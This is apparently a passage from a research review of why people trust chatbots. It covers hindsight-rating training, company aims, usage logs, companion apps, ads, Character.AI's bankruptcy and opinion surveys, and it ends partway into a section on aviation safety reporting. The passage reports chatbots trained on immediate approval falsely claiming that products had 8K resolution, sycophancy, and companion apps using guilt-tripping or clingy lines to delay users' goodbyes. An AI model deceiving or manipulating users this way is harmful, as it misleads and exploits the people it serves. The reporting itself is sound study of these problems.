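- Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

When chatbots were trained on customers' immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to customers fell below zero. One chatbot said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the training used ratings made with hindsight, satisfaction and benefit both rose.

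The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in these two ways:

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing. Yet they rated it as highly as the other chatbot until they learned what they had bought. A company that compared the two only by immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the honest one. Honesty also hardly lowered approval, whereas Naveed and Fain found that people liked an accuracy-first chatbot less. People may mind being told that their opinion is wrong more than being told that a television lacks a feature.

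The benefits extended somewhat beyond shopping. The model trained with hindsight also did better on general tests of truthfulness and privacy, but its score on a sycophancy test improved only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

This method would be much harder to use for personal advice. A buyer soon finds out whether a television has 8K resolution. To judge advice about a quarrel with a friend, the simulation would have to predict how the friend would respond to an apology and what the friendship would be like a year later. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation need not be perfect, because its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. But a simulation in which friends always rejected apologies would still teach the chatbot to advise against apologizing.

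Waiting longer also helps only if the developer measures the right thing. A company that rewarded its model when users were still returning after a month might be rewarding attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, friendly chatbots increased attachment without improving emotional health. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better guide than a thumbs-up, but it would still miss harms that users never trace to the chatbot.

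### Whether approval is a fair proxy for welfare

For many ordinary tasks, approval is a reasonable guide to whether an answer helped. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it and give a thumbs-down if it fails. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the preference data, people also favour truthful answers, and they often favour agreement most when the user is right. A developer who ignored approval would lose an easy source of information about which answers are wrong, unclear or unhelpful.

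This is a good argument for using approval as one signal among several, but a weaker one for relying on it alone, because success on ordinary tasks can hide failures elsewhere. Suppose 5% of conversations concern personal conflicts, and an update raises the share of thumbs-up ratings in those conversations from 70% to 90% by flattering people. If nothing else changes, the overall share rises by one percentage point. The company would see a modest improvement and might release the update.

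Training a model on users' approval can also make approval a worse guide to their welfare. In the shopping study, users' immediate ratings of the chatbot trained with hindsight correlated with how much they benefited from it, but there was no significant correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. A company might find that approval tracks welfare with its current model, train the next model to maximise approval, and end up with ratings that no longer measure welfare well.

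Developers can keep training on approval while correcting for its known bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often the preferred answers wrongly agree with users on each kind of claim, and rebalancing the data where this happens too often. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They prove that, in an idealised setting, the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. They have not tested the penalty in full training. It also requires a program that can detect when a user is wrong, which is harder to build for quarrels described by only one side than for trivia.

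## What deployed chatbots and their makers' records show

Companies that run chatbots know far more than outsiders about how people use them. They have published a little of what they know in statements of their aims, studies of their own logs and, in one case, papers filed with a bankruptcy court. Outside researchers have also tested some of the products. These records describe products with millions of users, but almost none of the records measure trust directly.

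### What makers say they aim for

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for". It added that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

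Someone who comes back every month for help with lab results has probably found the earlier answers useful. But some people in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, and they might well come back too.

OpenAI argued that its goals align with its users' because people whom ChatGPT helps will keep subscribing. This is Hardin's idea of encapsulated interest, but an incentive to keep subscribers gives the company little reason to prevent harms that users do not notice.

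Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document about how the company wants its model to behave, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. People go back to such a person because they gain something from it, not out of compulsion. A count of return visits cannot distinguish these two reasons, so a company with this aim would have to ask people why they came back or find out how their lives were going.

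Other companies speak more openly about engagement. Meta's engineers reported training its chatbot characters for engagement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company behind the companion app Character.AI called it an "entertainment platform" in its bankruptcy papers and cited its "large and engaged user base". Its competitor Replika instead advertises itself as "The AI companion who cares".

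Companies can easily publish their aims, so their decisions when those aims conflict with growth are better evidence of their priorities. OpenAI's record is mixed. It released the sycophantic update of April 2025 but withdrew it within days. In August it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The example it published has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI did not say how many people stop chatting when they see the reminder.

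OpenAI also said that ChatGPT should help people think through personal decisions, such as whether to leave a boyfriend, without deciding for them. Outsiders can check this kind of promise. Conlon and Schwardmann found that every model they tested tilted towards users' initial leanings. They did not ask about breakups, but their finding suggests that a chatbot can leave a decision to the user and still push them towards what they already wanted.

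### Emotional use in ChatGPT's logs

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied how often people engage emotionally with ChatGPT. They had a language model label more than 3 million conversations so that no human had to read them. The model first checked for broad signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. If it found any, it checked for more specific behaviour, such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot using a pet name.

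The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. In a separate set of about 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text.

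Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. The researchers examined about 6,000 power users, who mostly spoke English. For most signs of emotional use, the majority of these users showed the sign in fewer than about 1% of their conversations, or never. Among the top tenth of users, the signs appeared regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

Researchers could therefore learn little about the people most likely to be affected from an average over all users. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users at the time. If one in a thousand used it as heavily and emotionally as that small group, that would have been 400,000 people, but a survey of 1,000 typical users would probably have included only one of them.

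The researchers also followed power users over time. Among those with at least 14 days of use, signs of emotional use mostly stayed level or became less common, though they became more common in a small minority. This counts against the idea that heavy use usually draws people into ever more emotional conversations. However, people entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use, so some may have been at a peak and would have calmed down anyway. The researchers also can't tell from the logs whether a person whose use became more emotional was responding to the chatbot or to something else, such as a divorce.

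In November 2024, 4,076 ChatGPT users answered a short survey. Only a minority of both power users and other users considered ChatGPT a friend or found talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, though both views were slightly more common among power users. People who called it a friend also showed more signs of emotion in their conversations. The survey probably missed many voice users, because it appeared only on the website and voice mode was at first available only on phones.

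These logs show what people said to ChatGPT but not whether the conversations helped them. A widow who talks about her grief every evening might be recovering or withdrawing from her family, and her conversations could get the same labels either way. The logs don't measure trust either. Partly because of these limits, Phang and colleagues also ran the trial with Fang and colleagues, where they could ask people about loneliness and dependence.

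### Goodbyes in companion apps

When a user says goodbye, an app that earns money from their time has a reason to delay them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six popular apps do at this point. They had GPT-4o chat with each app for four exchanges, sent a goodbye message, and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app, and two people then judged which replies were emotionally manipulative:

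| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37%. Most often, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In other cases it implied that leaving would hurt it, pressed the user to answer a question, or hinted at something they would miss. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which is legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its result fits the idea that apps manipulate users when they earn more from longer use, but it is only one app.

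The audit does not show that companies planned these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users create many of Character.AI's characters. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object to a goodbye whatever the company wants. The companies are still responsible for allowing these replies, and the result for Flourish suggests that an app can avoid them.

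To find out whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 Americans to talk with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie either wished them a peaceful day or used one of five kinds of manipulative line from the audit. People could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a single goodbye exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two:

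| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks whether they are leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
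| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five lines kept people talking for longer, and people rated each one as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye. The researchers did not measure trust, but people probably trust a chatbot less when they think it is manipulating them, so a line that raises engagement may also lower trust.

Enjoyment was not why people stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing made them more curious, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing than people who got an ordinary goodbye. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative line. In 75% of these, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of people replied politely, including one who told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too".

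How much such tactics hurt a company seems to depend on how unpleasant they are. The clingy and controlling lines raised people's intention to quit by 24 to 28 points. The promise of one more thing did not raise it, although it kept people longest and they recognised it as manipulative. A company that measured only the minutes gained might adopt all five lines, while one that also tracked cancellations would probably drop the clingy ones and keep the promise of one more thing.

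These effects are smaller than the headline figure of "up to 14×" makes them sound. People who got an ordinary goodbye sent almost no further messages, so even three or four messages are many times more. The longest average delay was about a minute and a half. Different people took part in the experiments on staying longer and on intending to quit, and those who rated their intention to quit had only read an exchange, so no one was observed staying longer and then quitting an app. The ordinary goodbye they read was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put some of them off and made the milder tactics look harmless by comparison.

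### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, three days after publishing its aims, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some complained that the change had disrupted their work, while others wrote as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

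The protests are some evidence that GPT-4o had helped people. A novelist who had spent months learning to get useful edits from it lost something of value, and so did someone who used it to calm down before difficult phone calls. The first withdrawal was also sudden, so people had no time to adapt. Long-term users can compare a bad week with the chatbot to a bad week without it, which outside critics can't do for them.

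The protests are also evidence of attachment. Users of other chatbots have reacted similarly, and De Freitas and colleagues mention users' grief when Replika removed erotic roleplay. Phang and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users nine months before the first withdrawal. Both groups of users reported being sensitive to changes in its voice or personality, and power users reported slightly more distress. OpenAI had said that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

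People can miss a chatbot because it was good for them, because they depended on it, or both, so their sadness at losing it doesn't show whether it helped them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, friendly chatbots made people sadder at parting without improving their emotional health. But those people had used a chatbot chosen by researchers for only four weeks, whereas some people who mourned GPT-4o had chosen it themselves and used it for over a year.

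OpenAI could have learned more by withdrawing the model in stages. It could have removed the model for a randomly chosen half of regular users three months before the rest, and used surveys to compare the two groups' loneliness, sleep and work. The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that loneliness fell slightly when people gave up AI assistants, but this may not apply to people who thought of ChatGPT as a friend.

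The 0.1% figure does not show that few people cared about GPT-4o, because only paying customers could choose it by then and most ChatGPT users do not pay. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% can mean hundreds of thousands of people.

### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared what the makers of leading AI products said about advertising as of that May:

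| Product | Published policy |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below answers for some users of the free and Go plans, with no influence on the answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, chosen from the whole conversation, with a line explaining the connection |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some countries, within the AI summary |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats, but Meta may use chats to personalise ads on its other platforms |
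| Perplexity | Users can buy products, but advertisers cannot pay to appear among the related products |
| Claude | No ads, no influence from advertisers and no unrequested product placements |

OpenAI's promise covers the content of ChatGPT's answers, but the company still has a reason to want longer conversations. Advertisers on ChatGPT can pay per thousand views or per click, and when they pay for views, each extra message is a chance to show another ad.

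Suppose a chatbot promised one more thing when users said goodbye and got 3.4 extra messages each time, as Jessie did. At an invented price of $20 per thousand ad views, with one ad per message, each goodbye would earn about 7 cents, and a million would earn $68,000. A company could therefore keep its promise about answers and still have a conflict of interest. ChatGPT was not among the apps in the audit, and this example does not suggest that it uses such lines.

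Anthropic's refusal of ads removes this reason to prolong conversations, though the company still wants subscribers to renew. The refusal is also easier to check than OpenAI's promise that advertisers won't affect ChatGPT's answers, because users would see ads in Claude but can't see whether an advertiser has influenced an answer. The more income Anthropic gives up by refusing ads, the stronger the evidence that it cares about users, but outsiders don't know how much it gives up.

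Qiu and Mei propose a way to define this hidden influence:

Commercial influence = chance of recommending a product with the commercial arrangement − chance without it

For example, a chatbot might recommend a certain brand of running shoe in 12% of relevant conversations without a deal and 18% with one, an influence of 6 percentage points. No runner could detect this from their own conversation, but the company running the chatbot could measure it by asking the same questions with and without the deal. It could also let an independent auditor repeat the test.

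Ad labels are most useful when an ad names a product. Qiu and Mei point out that a chatbot could also describe a whole type of product favourably, steer a user towards an action such as booking a trip, or slowly change what the user wants. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented product in which advertisers bid to insert content into the answers themselves, though researchers have designed several ways to do this.

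Experiments suggest that many people would not notice such ads. Qiu and Mei cite several in which people often missed ads woven into a chatbot's answers, or found those answers at least as helpful as answers without ads. In one, Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. People had trouble spotting the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and the answers less trustworthy.

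Ads can also make the answers worse. *GEM-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared giving the model an ad before it started writing with inserting the ad into a finished answer. On questions about travel, recipes and software, answers written after the model received the ad scored 55 for trust and 62 for accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 90. Answers with the ad inserted afterwards scored about 70 and 80.

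This supports keeping ads separate from the writing of answers, as OpenAI says it does. However, language models gave most of the scores, with a check against human ratings. Both methods also added ads, so the comparison cannot show how much an ad lowers trust compared with no ad.

In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 48 people in April 2025 about ads in chatbot answers. 65% called the ads unacceptable and 4% acceptable, and the most common worry was about trust and objectivity. But the sample was small, and most respondents had never seen the kind of ads they were judging. People may object to ads and still keep using a free chatbot that shows them.

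### Character.AI

People use Character.AI to talk with AI characters, many of them created by other users. Several families sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using Character.AI, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged in a complaint that Character.AI encouraged suicide, self-injury and isolation. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which might seem to be a clear case of users abandoning a harmful product.

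The company's finances suggest a different explanation. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes a sworn declaration by the company's chief executive. According to the declaration, about 12 million people used the platform each month, and active users averaged about two hours a day on it. Monthly subscription income rose from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Ads, which the company introduced in mid-2025, brought in another $2.5 million that August. The company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

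Bot Mutiny, citing figures from the news site 404 Media, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026. That is about $7 million a month, before staff and legal costs, while its income from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

Heavy use was part of the problem. If all 12 million users averaged two hours a day, the company earned less than one cent per hour of conversation. Heavy users of a companion app are valuable to its maker only if they bring in more money than their conversations cost. A company earning this little per hour has a reason to shorten conversations or earn more from each, for example through ads.

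Harm to users may still have contributed to the bankruptcy. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. But Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the filings describe the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems. Courts, regulators and investors can put pressure on a company without its users losing trust in it.

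Some figures suggest that users left. The Kentucky Attorney General reported over 20 million monthly users in January 2026, and the declaration that October gave about 12 million. People who had read about the deaths may have been among those who left. But the company had begun to bar teenagers from open-ended chats in October 2025, amid lawsuits and pressure from regulators, as Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). It had also switched to cheaper technology and added ads, either of which could have driven people away. The two figures may also count users differently.

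Subscription income, however, was higher in August 2026 than before the lawsuits. This does not prove that subscribers trusted the company, which credits the growth to marketing and other efforts. Some subscribers may not have heard about the deaths, and others may have thought the danger applied only to teenagers.

The platform has also survived the company's failure. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said on 2 December that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform and that it would keep running. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Researchers could test whether users leave a platform because it has harmed people by comparing how many adults left Character.AI and competing apps in the weeks after each lawsuit became news, and by asking those who left what they had heard.

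## Surveys and interviews of users

Usage logs show how often people talk to chatbots, but researchers usually rely on surveys and interviews to learn whether people trust them. In the United States, chatbot use has grown quickly since 2024, while confidence in the companies that make chatbots has stayed low. These findings are compatible because they come from different questions. A person can believe a chatbot's answer, distrust the company that provides it and expect AI to harm society.

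### More use without more confidence

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults on 17–23 February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, compare some of the answers with those from August 2024:

| US adults | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 33% | 49% |
| Have a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 8% | 8% |
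| Have not too much or no confidence in those companies | 59% | 59% |
| Have not too much or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 67% |

In 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, but in 2026 it asked everyone whether they "ever use" one. The older wording would have counted someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up, so the change probably doesn't explain the increase. By June 2026 the share using chatbots was 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

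Average confidence in AI companies held steady as use grew, but a gap opened between Democrats and Republicans. The two groups had about the same confidence in 2024. By 2026, 65% of Democrats lacked confidence in these companies, compared with 53% of Republicans. Some of these answers may therefore reflect people's politics more than their experience with chatbots.

In the United States, 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one and 31% expected equal amounts of both. Younger adults use chatbots more than older adults, yet they are more pessimistic. Among those under 30, 48% expected a negative effect, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over, according to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026). Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had become less favorable after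 two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

### Use and wariness in 47 countries

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues found a similar gap between use and trust in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. They found that 66% of people used AI regularly, but 54% were wary about trusting it. The consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne funded the survey, which ran from November 2024 to mid-January 2025.

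These two figures conflict less than they seem to. "Regularly" meant at least every few months, and only 38% used AI every week. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to answer the trust questions about generative AI, AI that helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment, AI that helps managers decide whom to hire, or AI in general. Someone who used ChatGPT every day but did not want an algorithm to judge their job application could therefore count as a regular user who was wary of AI.

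People trusted AI's technical ability to give helpful results more than its safety, security and ethics. This is close to the distinction between capability and care, although a system can be unsafe because its makers are careless or greedy, or because the problem is hard.

Two in three employees in the survey said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes because of AI. Some people who call themselves wary of AI presumably still use its answers unchecked, perhaps because they are short of time.

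People trust AI more in countries where more of them use it. In emerging economies such as India and Nigeria, 80% of people used AI regularly and 57% trusted it, compared with 58% and 39% in advanced economies. Over time, however, use rose while trust fell. Bailiwick Express reports that people were less trusting and more worried than in the team's previous survey, conducted just before the release of ChatGPT. That comparison is limited to 17 countries, and each survey sampled different people, so it cannot show whether those who started using AI were the ones who lost trust.

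### What each question measures

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to explain her blood test. She believes the explanation because earlier ones matched what her doctor told her. She also suspects that the company will make money from her health data, and she expects her brother to lose his job because of AI. These beliefs concern the system's performance, the company's motives, and AI's effect on other people, respectively. Better explanations would give her little reason to change her mind about the company or her brother's job.

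Several other surveys asked about one or more of these. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 1,090 Americans for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means* (2026) covers dozens of countries. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) questioned more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds for its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*.

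| What people judged | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information provided by AI | NORC, US, November 2025 | 50% had some or a lot of trust |
| News from chatbots | Reuters Institute, global, 2026 | 20% trusted it |
| Whether chatbots act in people's best interests | CIP, global, 2025 | 55% trusted them to |
| Whether AI companies do what is right | CIP, global, 2025 | About 34% trusted them to |
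| Whether AI companies do what is best for their users | CNN poll reported by ABC News, US, 2026 | 69% trusted them "a little" or "not at all" |
| AI's effect on society over 20 years | Gottfried and colleagues, US, February 2026 | 16% expected a positive effect |

Survey results depend on the wording of the answer options as well as the subject. In NORC's survey, 5% of Americans had "a lot" of trust in information from AI and another 45% had "some". A journalist could therefore report either that half of Americans trust AI or that very few trust it a lot.

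### Trust in the chatbot and trust in its maker

CIP's survey is unusual because it asked the same people about chatbots and the companies behind them. Trust in chatbots was 21 points higher. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* says that people rated how far they trusted chatbots "to act in their best interests", which is a question about care rather than ability. Many people apparently think that a chatbot will look after them even though they doubt the company that built it. The gap is therefore hard to explain as trust in a chatbot's ability combined with doubt about its maker's motives.

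This may be because people know the chatbot from friendly conversations and the company from news about lawsuits and layoffs. But the two questions also set different standards. A company might serve its users well and still fail "to do what is right", for example by training its models on writers' work without permission. CIP would have to ask about the chatbot and the company in the same words to show how much of the gap comes from the difference between them.

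CIP's participants may also be unusual. CIP calls its samples representative, but 67% of participants used AI for emotional support at least monthly. In Pew's February survey, only 10% of American adults, or 20% of chatbot users, ever did so. Differences between countries may explain part of the gap, but CIP's participants also answered through an AI-based interface, which probably appeals to people who already like AI.

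Most polls do not separate trust in an AI system's answers from trust in the company that makes it. For *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), the polling company Morning Consult asked people whether they trusted each AI brand "to do the right thing". Someone who says they trust ChatGPT to do so might mean its answers, its maker OpenAI, or both. The same problem affects the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), in which 29% of people said they trusted ChatGPT and 18% said they trusted Google's Gemini. These figures could reflect how well people know each product.

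The institution offering a chatbot seems to affect how much people trust it. In the global study, people had high confidence in universities and healthcare institutions to use AI in the public interest, while those in advanced economies had less confidence in big technology companies. Similarly, people in the German survey trusted their university's own chatbot more than ChatGPT, though the university chatbot's better privacy terms may also have helped.

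People can believe that a company has selfish motives and still expect its product to work. In a CBS News (2026) poll of American adults in May, 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and 68% thought they were trying to make tasks easier for people, so at least 46% thought both. A user with both beliefs could reasonably trust a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet, since a company that wants power also wants customers. The same user might hesitate to tell it about an affair.

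### Help for oneself and harm to others

In June 2026 Pew surveyed 3,488 American adults about AI and health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Of these users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful.

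Pew's finding is weaker evidence of good health advice than it sounds. Pew asked only people who still used chatbots for health, which left out anyone who had stopped after a bad answer. Warren and colleagues also found that users cannot always tell when an answer is wrong.

People can find information helpful without being willing to make themselves vulnerable. When Pew asked the same users how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 29% said extremely or very comfortable, 42% said somewhat, and 26% said not too or not at all. This question comes closer to measuring trust, and the answers were much more divided than those about helpfulness.

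People are also less sure of their ability to judge health information from AI than from a doctor. In KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026), a survey of 2,480 Americans by a health policy organisation, 56% were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether health information from AI was true, compared with 80% for information from a doctor and 61% for social media. This confidence is not the same as trust in AI, since someone might feel confident because they assume that AI is usually right, or because they assume that it is usually wrong and check everything.

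Opinions about emotional support are more negative. Pew asked all adults in the June survey, including the half who don't use chatbots, whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support:

| Support with | Help more than hurt | Hurt more than help | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 19% | 39% | 14% | 27% |
| Depression | 17% | 36% | 14% | 33% |
| Stress | 22% | 29% | 18% | 31% |

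Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support, but 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots mostly hurt lonely people who use them.

People report much less harm to themselves. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) describes a survey of 496 Americans in which 10% said talking to chatbots had made them less lonely, 5% said it had made them lonelier, and 45% had noticed no change. The other 40% had never used one. In Pew's February survey, 13% of chatbot users said chatbots helped their relationships with other people, 15% said chatbots hurt those relationships, and 72% said neither.

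Both sets of answers could be right, because most people use chatbots for practical tasks, while Pew's June question was about people who turn to them when lonely or depressed. Emotional use was also concentrated in a small group in ChatGPT's logs.

But people may also be wrong about themselves. A rise in loneliness as small as the one in the French trial is easy to miss, since nobody can compare their month with the same month without a chatbot. The opinions about other people are no more reliable, because many of those who gave them have never used a chatbot and may have been influenced more by news reports about suicides than by anything they had seen firsthand.

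### The reasons people give

Some people don't use chatbots because they distrust the makers. Pew asked non-users how much each of five reasons mattered. The most common major reason was a lack of interest (60%), followed by concern about how their personal information would be used (54%) and doubt that the information would be accurate (45%). Only 29% said not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason.

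Users mostly mention convenience and usefulness as reasons for using chatbots. In the June survey, 28% of all adults said they used chatbots to get health information quickly, 25% to work out what was causing symptoms, and 22% because the information was cheap or free. The Reuters Institute found that the most common reasons people gave for getting news from chatbots were wanting more depth or explanation (42%) and thinking AI is faster (39%). Fewer (23%) said they simply preferred interacting with a chatbot.

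Enjoyment seems to matter less for most users, many of whom evidently use chatbots for practical purposes. In February, 36% of chatbot users told Pew they enjoyed using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, 38% said "some", and 25% said not too much or not at all. But 61% said chatbots made them more productive.

People could choose only from the reasons on the list, so these answers do not show that perceived care is unimportant. None of Pew's eight health reasons was about feeling understood. The closest, chosen by 18% of adults, was getting information that they were uncomfortable talking about. When CIP asked directly about emotional support, one in five people said they would rely on an AI for it even knowing that it wasn't "genuine". For them, the support does not seem to depend on believing that anyone cares.

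Interviews let people give reasons that no one had thought to list. The students Pal and colleagues interviewed, for example, mentioned late-night availability and not wanting to bother teaching assistants. A survey that asked only how much they trusted AI would have missed both reasons. But interview studies usually have few participants, and people who agree to talk about their chatbot may have stronger feelings about it than other users do.

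People in surveys and interviews may also be mistaken about why they trust an AI system. If an interviewer had asked Cheng and colleagues' participants why they trusted the flattering chatbot, many would probably have mentioned its fairness rather than its flattery. Experiments that vary one feature at a time, such as competence, avoid this problem.

### Whether use leads to trust

People who use AI more also trust it more. In NORC's survey, 80% of those who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in its information, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of those who never used it. NORC says this suggests that trust and use reinforce each other and that familiarity appears to build confidence.

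The same pattern could arise if people who already trust AI are more likely to use it, even if using it changes no one's mind. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people trust information from AI before using it. If 40 of them become daily users, along with 10 of the 50 who don't trust it, then 80% of daily users will trust AI, compared with 20% of those who never start. These percentages match NORC's figures for its most and least frequent users. Disappointed users may also quit, which would raise the average trust of those who remain.

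NORC asked about trust only once, so its data cannot show whether trust or chatbot use came first. In Pew's surveys, confidence in AI companies did not rise between 2024 and 2026, even though millions of people started using chatbots. This hints that using chatbots does not make people much more confident in the companies, although bad news about the companies could have cancelled out an increase. Familiarity might therefore build trust in a chatbot's answers without building trust in its maker.

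The link between trust and use may also depend on whether people choose to use a product. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. In countries where people trusted chatbots more for news, they also used them more, and this relationship was much stronger than the one for social media. The Reuters Institute attributes the difference to people turning to chatbots for news deliberately but often coming across news on social media while doing something else, so they may keep getting news from social media even if they trust it little.

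If that is right, the link between trust and use could weaken as companies build AI into products people already use. In Pew's February survey, 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, compared with 49% who used a chatbot. Many of those readers were searching for a list of websites and found an AI summary above it, so reading it is weak evidence of whether they trust it.

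## How people came to trust other technologies and professions

Few airline passengers can tell whether an engine is sound, and few patients know whether a pill cured them or they would have recovered anyway. Similarly, people who ask chatbots for personal advice rarely learn how things would have gone without it. In aviation, medicine, motoring and finance, outsiders or the law took over some of the checking that customers could not do. Social media became hugely popular without comparable checks.

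### Aircraft and confidential reports

American regulators must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and independent investigators publish the causes of crashes. Another safeguard came out of an accident in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control instruction and descended too early (NASA, 2021). Another airline's crew had earlier narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but not other companies, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

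In 1976 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore set up a confidential system to which pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near-misses. The FAA pays for the system and gives limited immunity from penalties to people who report. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, runs it. The system has received more than 2 million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

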